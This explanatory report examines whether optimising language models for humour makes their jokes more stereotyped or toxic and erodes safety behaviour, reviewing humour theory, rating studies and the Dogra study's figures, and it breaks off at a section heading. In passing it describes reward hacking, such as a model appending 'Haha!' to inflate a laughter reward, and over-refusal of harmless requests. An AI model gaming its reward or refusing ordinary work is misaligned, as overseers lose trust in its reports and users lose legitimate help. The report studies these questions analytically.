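# Does optimising language models for humour erode their safety behaviour?

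## What does optimising a model for humour mean, and what could it erode?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and the chatbots that run on such models write jokes on request. Optimising a model for humour means using any method that steers its output towards a higher humour score, which is a number or label that a person or an automatic judge gives a text for how funny it is. Many human jokes rely on insults and on beliefs about groups, so optimising for humour might make a model's jokes more harmful. It might also weaken the model's safety behaviour on requests that have nothing to do with jokes.

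A joke might start from a neutral setup, such as "My uncle gave up accountancy and opened a bakery." One punchline is a pun: "He kneaded the dough." Another relies on the stereotype that accountants are dull: "Every loaf is plain, and he files them by date." An automatic scorer might give the pun 5 out of 10 and the stereotype 7. A program that keeps the higher-scoring joke will then keep the stereotype, though nobody asked for one. The harm is trifling when the joke is about accountants, but the same procedure could produce something much nastier about a nationality or a religion.

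Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, studied this problem by rating jokes for humour and harm together. One joke they print, from the model OLMo-2 7B, puns on the word "bar" and leans on the "drunk Irish" stereotype at the same time, so the two devices can share a punchline. Dogra and colleagues write the usual goal of a humour system as

j* = argmax H(j)

which means: of all possible jokes j, take the one with the highest humour score H. The formula has no term for harm. If a stereotype raises H, the system favours it, and if a stereotype leaves H unchanged, the system has no reason to avoid it.

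### From a request to a change of character

The lightest way to optimise a model for humour is to ask it to be funny. Dogra and colleagues gave models the body of a joke and told them to complete it, "making the whole thing funny", in fewer than 50 words. They also used persona prompts, which go a little further. These told the model to "Speak exactly like" one of 50 famous comedians, such as Bob Hope or Robin Williams, copying that comedian's style and choice of words. Asking for a comedian's style also means asking for whatever subjects the model associates with that comedian, and some of those will be edgy.

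In best-of-n selection, the model writes n jokes, a scorer rates them, and the program keeps the top one. Lambert (2026) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these training methods, that this leaves the model unchanged. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) used this approach in a humour-writing contest, which they describe in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*. Three models supplied 50 candidates per task, and a filter removed near-duplicates and jokes that broke the contest's rules. A ranking model, which they had fitted to human choices between pairs of jokes, then picked from the rest.

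A larger n makes it more likely that a batch contains an unsafe output. If a model writes an offensive punchline once in fifty attempts, a batch of five has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of fifty about a 64% chance. Whether the reader sees that punchline depends on the scorer.

Removing a prompt or a selection step restores the original model, but training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its replies. In the simplest form, fine-tuning on jokes, the developer adjusts the weights so that each example joke becomes more probable, word by word. For *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had larger models write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, in six comic styles such as the Cynic and the Absurdist. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate another model's output, compared the jokes in pairs, and the ten best for each prompt became training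 data. Best-of-n generates and selects jokes in much the same way, but fine-tuning also changes the weights to favour the winning jokes, and the model may learn whatever else those jokes have in common.

Training on human preferences starts with people marking the funnier of two jokes. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer fits a reward model to those choices so that it can score any text, then trains the joke-writing model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the weights so that the chosen joke becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. Unlike plain fine-tuning, both methods also push the model away from the kinds of jokes people reject, so if those are mostly the cautious ones, the model could learn to be less cautious. Developers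 often replace the people with an LLM judge, as Ajayi and Mitra did for their 6,000 pairs, so the model trains on an estimate of human taste.

In each round of reinforcement learning on a humour score, the model writes, a scorer rates the attempts, and an algorithm makes the better ones more likely. This needs no fixed set of jokes. The blog post *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1* describes a simple version, in which the small model Qwen3-8B wrote jokes and the rating from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the reward. Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, used a setup closer to ordinary conversation. Two models chat over an office task, such as sorting a supply closet, and the partner sometimes teases or complains. Part of the reward is the probability that another model, standing in for an audience, would begin its next turn with laughter.

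Training of this kind optimises strongly for whatever the scorer measures, which can lead to reward hacking, where the model earns a high reward through a flaw in the measurement rather than through the behaviour the reward was meant to encourage. For example, ending a reply with "Haha!" might raise the predicted laughter without making the reply any funnier. Harmful jokes are reward hacking if the scorer overrates stereotypes, but if the audience really does laugh at them, the training is working as specified and the fault lies in the specification. Lambert explains that most developers also subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. This limits how far the model moves, regardless of whether its puns are becoming better or crueller.

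Character training aims to make a model show a described personality in all its replies, whether the user asks about tax or requests a joke. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) defines each of eleven personas with about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona is a warm assistant that may tease the user, "provided it remains respectful", while the sarcastic one "pokes holes in nonsense". A larger model answered prompts in character, the model being trained answered them plainly, and DPO trained it towards the in-character answers. A further round of training used 12,000 texts in which the model described itself or conversed with itself in its new character. Because it targets every reply, character training has the broadest reach of the methods, although a gentle persona may well push a model less hard towards extremes than reinforcement learning on a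 raw humour score.

### Harm within jokes and behaviour outside jokes

Harm within jokes means stereotypes, abuse or other harmful content in the humorous text itself. Researchers mostly track it with two ratings. Stereotypicality is how much a text relies on a fixed belief about a social group, and toxicity is how abusive, hateful or demeaning the text is. Under a widely used definition from Google's Jigsaw unit, a comment is toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a conversation. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) points out that this definition depends more on how a person says something and its effect than on the topic.

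The two ratings can therefore differ. The joke about the accountant's loaves relies on a stereotype but is hardly toxic, and a crude insult to one named person can be toxic without any stereotype. A person, an LLM judge or a classifier (a smaller model built for that one task) can give either rating. Dogra and colleagues used both kinds of automatic rater, and the LLM judge chose one of three labels on each scale, such as not toxic, mildly toxic or severely toxic.

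Behaviour outside jokes is what the model does on requests unrelated to humour. It includes giving honest advice, such as telling a user that a business plan is bad, and refusal, which means declining a request. Refusal is distinct from safety. *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization* (2026) tests humorisation, the rewriting of a serious text as a funny one, and records refusal and safety as separate yes-or-no measures. A model that agrees to turn a news item into a joke and writes a harmless one has behaved safely without refusing. Models can also refuse too much. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that declined to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, where "kill" is the ordinary term for stopping a program.

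A model could plausibly write cruel jokes on request and still refuse every dangerous question. Maiya and colleagues print several answers to the question "Where can I buy steroids?" The original model replies that it can't help. The sarcastic version suggests that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, then points to legal supplements. Both answers are refusals that differ only in manner.

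Conversely, a model might stick to clean puns but learn to take nothing seriously, so that it shrugs off a question about chest pain. Training on jokes directly shapes only the model's jokes, and its effect on other responses depends on how the model generalises. Narrow training does sometimes have broad effects. For example, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can produce broad harmful behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

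### Four claims and the evidence each would need

Someone who says that optimising for humour is unsafe could mean any of four things.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Harm and rated funniness go together | Ratings of humour and harm for one batch of jokes |
| Selecting for funniness selects for harm | The winning jokes, next to random picks from the same candidates |
| Training for funniness makes jokes more harmful | Jokes on the same prompts, before and after training |
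| Training for funniness weakens safety outside jokes | Replies to unrelated prompts, before and after training |

Each step down the table needs its own evidence. Suppose jokes about politics are rated both funnier and more toxic than jokes about baking. Ratings for harm and funniness will then correlate across the whole batch. But best-of-n selection compares jokes on a single setup, and the funniest of ten jokes about baking may be no more toxic than the rest.

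Dogra and colleagues did not train a joke-writing model, so their experiments cannot show what humour training would do. Its effects may differ from those of selection. During training, a model may learn an easier way to score highly than using stereotypes, perhaps through wordplay or by exploiting a flaw in the scorer. Training may also go further than selection could, towards jokes that the original model would almost never have written. A good test compares the trained model with the original, and ideally also with a control model that had as much training on something other than humour, since extra training might shift safety behaviour whatever its subject.

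To test safety outside jokes, the prompts have to be free of humour. They should include dangerous requests, questions whose honest answer is unwelcome, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, to catch a model that has begun to refuse too much. Raters have to ignore tone, counting a joking refusal as a refusal and serious instructions for making a weapon as a failure.

### Why test this on jokes?

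Arithmetic would be a poor place to look for these effects, because a scorer can check a sum against the right answer. Lambert contrasts the question of who is president, which has a correct reply, with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which readers can rank only by preference. The same is true of jokes, and Tikhonov and Ivanov add that preferences among them vary with audience, context and culture, so a humour score always reflects somebody's taste or a machine's estimate of it.

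A joke also has to surprise. Ajayi and Mitra observe that standard training teaches a model to favour the most likely next word, which makes for predictable jokes. Optimising for humour can therefore push a model towards words it would normally not choose. Many of those words are unlikely because they are odd, but safety training deliberately made some of them unlikely.

Many good jokes also bend a social norm without quite giving offence, as several theories of humour hold. A scorer that is slightly too lenient about what counts as offensive will therefore reward some jokes that do offend.

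## Why might a funnier joke also be a more harmful one?

Psychologists disagree about what makes a joke funny, and therefore about whether harm makes it funnier. Harm plays the smallest role in incongruity theory. According to the theory, the setup creates an expectation, the punchline breaks it, and the listener laughs when they find an interpretation that makes sense of the punchline. The bakery joke works this way without demeaning anyone, because "He kneaded the dough" sounds first like a baker at work and then, with "kneaded" heard as "needed", like a man short of money.

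The listener needs some knowledge to reach that second reading, and a stereotype supplies it without explanation. "He files them by date" makes sense only to someone who knows the stereotype that accountants are dull and orderly. Most people in a culture know its stereotypes, including those who reject them, and a joke of fewer than 50 words has little room to build an expectation from scratch. Incongruity theory therefore gives a reason to expect stereotypes in short jokes, but no particular reason to expect abuse.

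Abuse matters more in superiority theory, which goes back to Plato, Aristotle and Hobbes. On this view, people laugh because someone else looks foolish or low. Sympathy gets in the way of laughing at someone, which *Uncover the Offensive Side of Disparagement Humor* describes as requiring an outsider's detachment from the victim. In the 1970s, the media researchers Dolf Zillmann and Joanne Cantor turned this into a theory about audiences. They showed people cartoons of unequal pairs, such as a teacher and a student, in which one of the two came off badly. *Seeing others suffer and enjoying it?* recounts that people who ranked below the victim found the cartoon funny, while people of the victim's standing did not.

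Under Zillmann and Cantor's disposition theory, a put-down is funnier the more the audience dislikes its target. So the same insult could raise a joke's humour score with one panel of raters and lower it with another, and a model trained on those scores would partly learn whom the raters dislike.

### Wrong and harmless at once

McGraw and Warren (2010), in *Benign Violations*, object that both ideas predict laughter where there is none. Killing a loved one by accident is incongruous and leaves the killer in a superior position, but is unlikely to be funny. They propose that people laugh when something seems both wrong and harmless at the same time. The violation need not be moral. A pun breaks a convention of language while remaining technically correct, and tickling is a mock attack. A violation can seem harmless because another norm permits it, because the listener cares little about the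 broken norm, or because the violation feels remote.

In their first experiment, 66 people on a university campus read four short scenarios, each in a version that broke a moral norm and a version that did not. On average 44% laughed at the violations and 5% at the harmless versions.

| Scenario | Called it wrong | Laughed |
|---|---|---|
| A company hires a rabbi to promote its pork | 21% | 62% |
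| A woman sells her virginity on eBay to pay family debts | 78% | 45% |
| A man snorts his dead father's ashes | 82% | 38% |
| The bride's mother pockets the tips at a wedding | 94% | 32% |

Every violation drew more laughter than any harmless version, but among the violations, the more people called a scenario wrong, the fewer laughed. Four scenarios are too few to establish a curve, and they differ in many ways besides wrongness, but laughter seems to peak at some level of wrongness rather than rise steadily with it.

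Amusement also depends on the audience. In another of their experiments, 39 students read about a church that raffled off a Hummer to attract members. The story amused 92% of those who never went to church and 62% of churchgoers, although about two thirds of each group also felt disgust. People can be amused by something they disapprove of, so a laugh is poor evidence that a joke did no harm.

McGraw and Warren give no formula, but a simple one shows why their theory implies a peak. Let v be the strength of the violation, and let t be the point at which a given audience stops seeing anything harmless in it. If the sense of harmlessness falls evenly from 1 to 0 as v rises from 0 to t, then

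funniness = v × (1 − v/t)

which is highest when v is half of t. Take a tolerant audience with t = 10 and a sensitive one with t = 4. Raising the violation from 2 to 4 lifts the joke's funniness from 1.6 to 2.4 for the tolerant audience and drops it from 1 to 0 for the sensitive one.

This makes correlations between harm and funniness hard to interpret. Harsher jokes will tend to be funnier in a batch of mild jokes, but less funny in a batch that is already harsh. A batch that spans the peak in funniness may show no correlation, even though harm affects how funny each joke is.

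### What people's ratings show

Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 7*, collected 10,000 short English texts for HaHackathon, a contest in detecting humour and offence. They took 8,000 from Twitter, some of them serious, and 2,000 from a set of Reddit jokes. Half of the Reddit jokes mocked a group that often attracts hate speech, and the other half mentioned such a group without mocking it.

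Twenty Americans read each text, five from each of four age bands between 18 and 70. They first decided whether the text was meant to be funny and, if so, rated its humour from 1 to 5. They also decided whether it was generally offensive, meaning that it targeted people simply for belonging to a group or would offend many readers. If so, they rated its offensiveness from 1 to 5. The jokes averaged 2.24 for humour. Among the 5,754 texts that at least one rater found offensive, offensiveness averaged 1.02, with each "no" counting as 0.

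The raters agreed far more about offence than about humour. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.518 for offence and only 0.124 for how funny a joke was. Part of the gap probably comes from the serious texts, most of which plainly offend nobody. But 0.124 is still very low, so a joke can have an average humour score that few people would give it. The contest also asked teams to predict which jokes would divide the raters. Roughly half did, and the winning system was right 49% of the time, which is about chance.

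Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Take it Personally*, reanalysed these data, with the raters' age and gender included. They kept 121,622 ratings of 6,918 texts and used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. The correlation was −0.13 between humour and general offence, and −0.19 between humour and personal offence, where the reader felt hurt or was hurt on someone else's behalf. So more offensive jokes were slightly less funny on average, but a correlation of −0.13 accounts for under 2% of the variation in ranks.

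The average also combines different patterns for men and women. Among men, humour ratings had almost no link with general offence, and only personal offence went with lower ratings. Among women, both kinds of offence went with lower humour ratings, and the link grew stronger with age. In one joke, the speaker claims to "help blind kids" and then explains that "blind" is the verb. Women gave it 1.3 for humour and 2.2 for offence, while men gave it 2.0 and 0.17. Men found a joke about condoms outside a gay bar more offensive and less funny than women did. In both cases the more offended group found the joke less funny, but these are extreme cases, because Meaney and colleagues picked them from the texts that most divided the sexes.

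These data include few truly offensive texts, so they provide little evidence about humour at the highest levels of offence. According to *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 7* (2021), a paper by one of the competing teams, 42% of the texts received no offence rating, and three quarters of the offensive ones scored 1.55 or less out of 5.

Older research on cartoons points strongly the opposite way. In *More Aggressive Cartoons Are Funnier*, McCauley, Woods and colleagues (1983) drew cartoons at random from two magazines and collected separate rankings of how funny and how aggressive they were. Across six studies, the two rankings correlated at between 0.49 and 0.90. However, magazine editors had already selected these cartoons. If editors print an aggressive cartoon only when it is very funny, including the rejected cartoons would have weakened the correlation.

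The two studies also measure different things. A reader can see that a cartoon is aggressive without minding it. Someone who reports being offended is saying, more or less, that the violation did not seem harmless, and under benign violation theory that should reduce the laughter. Aggression could therefore make jokes funnier while offence makes them less funny. An automatic toxicity rating is probably closer to the cartoon rankings than to felt offence, because it detects hostile language whether or not anyone in the audience is hurt, so a positive correlation between toxicity and a humour score would not contradict the HaHackathon figures.

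Whether aggressive humour is rated funnier than non-aggressive humour can even depend on who the raters are. Samson and Meyer (2010), in *Perception of aggressive humor in relation to gelotophobia, gelotophilia and katagelasticism*, had 185 people rate 28 cartoons for funniness from 0 to 5. Averaged over the two comic structures they used, men gave aggressive cartoons about 2.9 and non-aggressive ones about 2.3, while women gave aggressive cartoons about 2.0 and non-aggressive ones about 2.5. The non-aggressive cartoons were rated funnier overall because about two thirds of the participants were women. An all-male panel would have rated the aggressive cartoons funnier, and a panel with equal numbers of men and women would have rated the two types almost the same.

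Ratings also varied with personality. Katagelasticism, the enjoyment of laughing at others, correlated at 0.41 with how funny people found the aggressive cartoons but did not correlate with how funny they found the others. This fits disposition theory's emphasis on the audience, though katagelasticism is a general taste for ridicule rather than dislike of a particular target. Samson and Meyer also list earlier studies in which funniness rose with cruelty, others in which it rose and then fell, and one in which surprise and the resolution of the incongruity mattered more than cruelty.

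### Votes from a forum

HaHackathon paid a balanced panel to rate whatever texts it was given. Most large joke collections instead rely on votes from a forum's users. On Reddit, a joke's score is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. Users don't have to vote, mild reactions go unrecorded, and people put off by a forum's jokes tend to leave, so they no longer downvote them.

Suppose 1,000 people on a forum see each of two jokes. The first is divisive, so 200 people love it and vote it up, 100 hate it and vote it down, and 700 are barely amused and don't vote. The second pleases everyone a little, and 60 people vote it up. Subtracting downvotes from upvotes, the forum scores the divisive joke at 100 and the gentle one at 60. Now suppose all 1,000 people rate both jokes from 1 to 5. The gentle joke gets a 3 from everyone. The divisive joke gets a 5 from those who love it, a 1 from those who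 hate it and a 2 from the rest, so it averages only 2.5. If the 100 people who hate the divisive joke had already left the forum, its lead in votes would grow from 40 to 140.

Votes can therefore favour jokes that a minority loves, and on a forum that enjoys ridicule those may well be the harsh ones. Timing adds noise, because early upvotes make a joke more visible and bring in more votes. A model trained on such scores learns what that forum's active users rewarded, and nothing in the scores separates that from what is funny. Dogra and colleagues relied in part on a humour scorer built from r/Jokes, so this problem applies directly to their results. HaHackathon took its Reddit jokes from r/jokes and the milder r/cleanjokes, but used the new panel's ratings instead of votes.

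### Do disparaging jokes do any damage?

A joke that insults a group can hurt members of that group who read it. It is harder to tell whether the joke also changes how everyone else behaves. *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor* (Ford and Ferguson, 2004) proposes an answer called prejudiced norm theory. According to this theory, listeners who accept a disparaging joke as a joke stop judging its content critically. They then assume that the setting tolerates prejudice, and become more willing to express prejudice they already hold.

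*More than "Just a Joke"* (Ford, Boxer and colleagues, 2008) reports two experiments on men's hostile sexism, meaning open antagonism towards women. In one, hostile sexism predicted how much money men would give to a women's organisation after they read sexist jokes, but not after they read neutral jokes or sexist statements without humour. In the other, it predicted how much they cut from a women's organisation's budget after sexist comedy sketches. If this is right, the humour itself causes some of the harm, and a filter that judged a joke by its literal content would underestimate that harm.

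The effect seems to depend on the target. Mendiburo-Seguel and Ford (2019), in *The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice*, found that people in Santiago, Chile, thought prejudice against gay men more acceptable after reading jokes that disparaged them. Jokes disparaging politicians had no such effect. They attribute this to attitudes to gay men being in flux, so a joke could change people's sense of what was acceptable, whereas everyone already thought it fine to dislike politicians.

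More recent tests have given the theory less support. A 2013 experiment with 107 participants found that sexist jokes made men high in hostile sexism more likely to say they would act as the perpetrator did in described date rapes. In *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men*, McLatchie and Thomae (2023), the latter an author of the original study, ran two preregistered replications with 530 men in total. Neither reproduced the effect, and the three datasets together favoured no effect by about 25 to 1. The replications did not check whether participants were paying attention, and the men rated even the control jokes as moderately sexist, which may have weakened the comparison. McLatchie and Thomae do not think their result refutes prejudiced norm theory as a whole.

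Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*, showed 384 people a sexist or a non-sexist clip of the comedian Anthony Jeselnik. The sexist clip did not substantially change viewers' benevolent sexism (the belief that women are delicate and need protecting), but it slightly lowered women's interest in taking a leadership role. The test may have been weak, because a theory about people who accept a joke needs to be tested on an amused audience, and both clips had scored only about 2.2 out of 5 for funniness in a pilot study.

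Ford co-wrote the theory and is also an author of the donation and Santiago studies that support it. The preregistered tests have found little or none of the predicted release. The evidence that disparaging jokes harm the people they target is therefore stronger than the evidence that they influence bystanders, though even the effect Weber and colleagues found on women was small.

### When the prejudice is the butt

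Some jokes mention a stereotype to ridicule it. One example is "My uncle says immigrants are lazy. He says it every day at noon, when he gets up." The joke depends on a stereotype about immigrants, but it makes fun of the uncle. Anyone who treats every joke about a group as harmful will count this one as harmful too, and a model trained to avoid such jokes would be unable to write a good deal of satire.

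HaHackathon builds the distinction into its data. One of its jokes casts a "fat guy" as a kidnapper who turns out to be Santa, delivering the reader as somebody's Christmas present. The joke mentions that he is fat, but fatness is not the point. Weber and colleagues likewise allow that an audience might see Jeselnik's act as exposing how ugly the stereotypes are.

A satirist cannot count on that reading, though. Weber and colleagues cite several studies in which people with more sexist attitudes found sexist jokes funnier. A listener who agrees with the uncle may enjoy hearing the stereotype and ignore the rest. Much also depends on who tells the joke. Meaney and colleagues list the lack of a teller as a limitation of their data, because an audience may take the same joke differently from different people. A comedian's known views help a crowd tell satire from contempt, but a chatbot's user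 has much less of this context.

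## Do models' jokes score as funnier when they carry stereotypes or abuse?

Automatic scorers rate models' jokes as slightly funnier when the jokes carry stereotypes or abuse. Dogra and colleagues had six language models finish thousands of jokes. On average, jokes with a strong stereotype scored about 7% higher for humour than jokes with none, and severely toxic jokes scored about 7% higher than non-toxic ones. However, the link varies from model to model, and it reverses in one breakdown of the data.

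### Writing the jokes

The setups came from *The rJokes Dataset* (Weller and Seppi, 2020), a collection of more than 550,000 jokes from the Reddit forum r/Jokes that stores each setup separately from its punchline. Dogra and colleagues wanted harmless setups, so that any prejudice in a finished joke would come from the model. They used a classifier to find jokes containing stereotypes, removed the punchlines, and discarded any setups the classifier still flagged. They then sampled 10,000 of the remaining setups. A setup such as "My aunt has just passed her driving test" might qualify if the original punchline mocked women drivers.

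Every setup therefore looks innocent but once led to a stereotyped ending. This was deliberate, since it gives a model the opportunity to produce a stereotype, but it means the study can't show how often an ordinary request for a joke leads to one. The filter may also inflate the rate because the same classifier later rated the finished jokes. A setup that fell just short of the classifier's threshold would pass as neutral, and almost any punchline might then push the whole joke over it.

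The six models were OLMo-2 in three sizes (7B, 13B and 32B, where B stands for billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. All have openly available weights and are small by current standards. Each wrote five punchlines per setup, which produced 300,000 jokes from the plain prompt. Repeating this for each of the 50 comedian personas added 15 million.

### Scoring the jokes

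For a continuous humour score, Dogra and colleagues trained a regressor, a model that outputs a number, to predict how r/Jokes would receive a joke. Its target for each post was

log(upvotes + 1)

The logarithm stops a few very popular jokes from dominating the training. Going from 9 to 99 upvotes raises the target by as much as going from 99 to 999. On held-out jokes, the regressor's scores correlated at about 0.5 with the true values, so they accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation. The best model Weller and Seppi tried on the same task reached 0.47.

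Dogra and colleagues overstate an earlier finding when they write that *You Told Me That Joke Twice* (Baranov, Kniazhevsky and Braslavski, 2023) had identified this scorer as the best available. Baranov and colleagues tested an older classifier by Weller and Seppi, which gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a score. The classifier tied for first place at separating highly upvoted Reddit jokes from less popular ones, with an F1 (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.70. It averaged only 0.44 across ten datasets, although most of those required it to tell jokes from serious text, which is a different task.

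Baranov and colleagues also note that Reddit votes and paid raters' scores for humour are "quite different". In their data, 25% of 10,327 highly upvoted Reddit jokes contained an obscene word, against 14% of the same number of less popular ones. Votes might therefore favour harsher jokes, but the popular jokes were also longer, at 96 words on average against 41. They had more room for an obscene word, which may explain the whole difference.

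Other humour classifiers do seem to learn from offensive examples. *This joke is [MASK]* (2022) traced a classifier's decisions to the training texts that most influenced them. When the classifier recognised a joke, the ten most influential texts had an average offence score of 1.39, compared with 0.64 across all the training texts. For serious texts the figure was 0.45. If the r/Jokes regressor learned in a similar way, it might score a joke somewhat higher merely for sounding offensive.

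The second scorer was the LLM judge that also supplied the three-level harm labels. It rated humour as Not Funny, Amusing or Hilarious. Dogra and colleagues restricted its output to a single token (a word or piece of a word) and heavily boosted the probability of the three permitted labels, so it could not explain a rating or decline to give one.

The specialised classifiers found stereotypes in 55% of the plain-prompt jokes, and the judge found them in 58%. But the classifiers rated 71% of the jokes as toxic, compared with 35% for the judge. The estimated toxicity rate therefore depends mostly on the choice of rater, a problem that affects automatic judges more generally.

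### How much funnier?

Dogra and colleagues kept the punchline with the highest humour score from each set of five, then averaged the scores of these winners at each level of harm, as labelled by the judge. Jokes with no stereotype averaged 0.834, those with a subtle one 0.869, and those with a strong one 0.891. For toxicity, the corresponding averages were 0.844, 0.863 and 0.900.

The table below gives the change in average humour score relative to the same model's jokes without that kind of harm.

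| Model | Strong stereotype | Mild toxicity | Severe toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | +5% | +3% | +5% |
| OLMo-2 13B | +9% | −2% | +8% |
| OLMo-2 32B | +4% | +3% | +7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +6% | 0% | +7% |
| Ministral 8B | +6% | −2% | +6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | +7% | +20% | +4% |
| All six | +7% | +2% | +7% |

Jokes with strong stereotypes or severe toxicity scored higher in every model, which is the study's best evidence of a real link between harmful content and humour scores. The abstract reports a gain of 10% to 21%, but those figures are close to the largest effects in single models: 9% for stereotypes in OLMo-2 13B and 20% for mild toxicity in Mistral Small. Mildly toxic jokes made up only about 9% of Mistral Small's output, and in the other five models mild toxicity made almost no difference on average.

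A percentage gain is also hard to interpret when the score is a logarithm. Dogra and colleagues don't specify the base, but Weller and Seppi's prediction errors on nearly the same task are about 2.3 times as large, which is the ratio to expect if Dogra and colleagues used base 10 and Weller and Seppi used natural logarithms. In base 10, a score of 0.834 corresponds to 5.8 upvotes and 0.891 to 6.8. A strong stereotype would then correspond to about one extra upvote, on a forum where the median joke gets 5 and the top tenth get 103 or more. With natural logarithms, the gain would be smaller.

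The judge's labels show a bigger difference, at least for toxicity. These cover all five punchlines for each setup.

| Harm label | Not Funny | Amusing | Hilarious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stereotype | 12% | 19% | 69% |
| Subtle stereotype | 8% | 24% | 68% |
| Strong stereotype | 12% | 8% | 81% |
| Not toxic | 12% | 26% | 62% |
| Mildly toxic | 4% | 5% | 91% |
| Severely toxic | 9% | 8% | 83% |

Jokes with strong stereotypes were more likely than jokes without stereotypes to be rated Hilarious but just as likely to be rated Not Funny, so a smaller share fell in the middle category. Jokes with subtle stereotypes were no more likely to be rated Hilarious. Strong stereotypes may turn amusing jokes into hilarious ones. But the same judge rated both humour and stereotyping, and a judge that tends to pick extreme labels for vivid or forceful text would produce the same pattern.

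Dogra and colleagues found that 58% of the jokes labelled Hilarious were not toxic, although they write that toxic content dominates that category. Toxic jokes were more likely to get the label, but there were fewer of them. They also write in the abstract that stereotypical jokes appear 11% to 28% more often among the jokes marked funny. The 28% figure is actually a gap of 28 percentage points between mildly toxic and non-toxic jokes, so it concerns toxicity rather than stereotypes.

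Across all the jokes, humour had a rank correlation of 0.10 with stereotypicality and 0.21 with toxicity, which correspond to about 1% and 4% of the variation in ranks. With so many jokes, even a tiny correlation will be statistically significant, so the very small p-values that Dogra and colleagues report rule out chance but don't show that the correlations are strong. The human raters in Meaney and colleagues' study tended to find more offensive jokes slightly less funny, though they rated offence rather than hostile language.

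### When a different rater finds the stereotypes

Dogra and colleagues also sorted the jokes from one model, OLMo-2 13B, by the kind of stereotype they contained. The shares below are calculated from their published proportions.

| Kind of joke | Share of jokes | Of these, labelled Hilarious | Mean humour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotype | 18% | 70% | 0.780 |
| Religious stereotype | 3% | 77% | 0.747 |
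| Stereotype about a profession | 20% | 61% | 0.678 |
| Racial stereotype | 9% | 77% | 0.612 |
| Mentions such a group without a stereotype | 29% | 74% | 0.746 |
| Mentions no such group | 22% | 78% | 0.669 |

Dogra and colleagues stress that jokes with gender and religious stereotypes had the highest humour scores. But jokes that mentioned a group without stereotyping it scored 0.746, almost the same as jokes with religious stereotypes and well above those with stereotypes about professions or races. Only jokes with gender stereotypes scored clearly higher. So part of the apparent bonus for stereotypes may come from joking about people, whether or not the joke stereotypes them.

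They also point to the large number of Hilarious jokes with stereotypes about gender or professions, but jokes with those stereotypes were common overall. Contrary to the main finding, 68% of the jokes with any of the four stereotypes were labelled Hilarious, compared with 76% of the jokes without one.

The explanation is probably which system identified the stereotypes. The judge only rates how strong a stereotype is, so the sorting by kind presumably came from the specialised classifier. When the judge identifies the stereotypes in OLMo-2 13B's jokes, 73% of the stereotyped jokes are Hilarious, against 71% of the others. Both analyses have the same overall share of Hilarious jokes, 72%, so they appear to cover the same jokes with the same humour labels. For this model, the direction of the link depends on whether the same system rates both humour and stereotypes. Nobody has published this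 comparison for the other five models, though it would be simple to run.

The reversal does not apply straightforwardly to the continuous scores. Those came from the r/Jokes regressor, while the judge supplied the harm labels, so a single rater's bias cannot explain the 7% gain. However, Dogra and colleagues suggest that the regressor could have learned a bias towards stereotypes from Reddit's users.

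### Comedians and a request not to offend

In the persona experiment, Dogra and colleagues tested whether imitating a comedian makes the jokes more harmful. They subtracted the average harm rating without the persona from the average with it, using the same setups. According to the classifiers, the persona raised the share of stereotyped jokes from 55% to 59% and the share of toxic jokes from 71% to 76%. By the judge's ratings, the stereotyped share barely changed, from 57.8% to 58.7%, while the toxic share rose from 35% to 39%.

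The models behind these averages differed widely. The share of Mistral Small's jokes that the judge labelled toxic rose from 28% to 41%, while Llama's rose by less than one percentage point. The share of OLMo-2 13B's jokes containing stereotypes fell from 57% to 54%.

The 50 comedians include some who built careers on insults or taboo subjects, such as Don Rickles, Lenny Bruce and Richard Pryor, as well as gentler performers such as Dick Van Dyke and Mary Tyler Moore. Dogra and colleagues accept that the personas may explain part of the rise. Separate results for each comedian would help, and so would testing a persona who isn't a comedian, because telling a model to speak exactly like any particular person might make its output less restrained. The experiment shows that a popular kind of prompt makes jokes somewhat more harmful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of asking for more humour.

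The opposite instruction also had a limited effect, working fairly well against stereotypes but hardly at all against toxicity. When Dogra and colleagues told two of the models to complete the joke "without being offensive", the share of stereotyped jokes fell from 61% to 52% for OLMo-2 13B and from 61% to 44% for the 8B Mistral model. The share of toxic jokes fell only from 48% to 46% and from 27% to 26%, respectively.

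Even those small falls in toxicity are uncertain. The 8B Mistral model's toxic share under the ordinary prompt was 27% in this experiment but 33% in the main one, although the condition should have been the same. That gap is several times larger than the effect of the instruction.

Dogra and colleagues infer that harm is partly built into what the models have learned about jokes, and suggest that for many setups a model has no likely way to be funny without being toxic. That is possible, but more than half of OLMo-2 13B's jokes and nearly three quarters of the Mistral model's were already non-toxic under the ordinary prompt. Showing that some setups leave no clean option would require counting the setups for which all five punchlines are toxic. The models may also be poor at following the instruction, or the judge may be scoring a joke's subject and not its treatment, in which case a clean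 joke about a funeral could still be rated toxic.

### Are harmful punchlines surprising?

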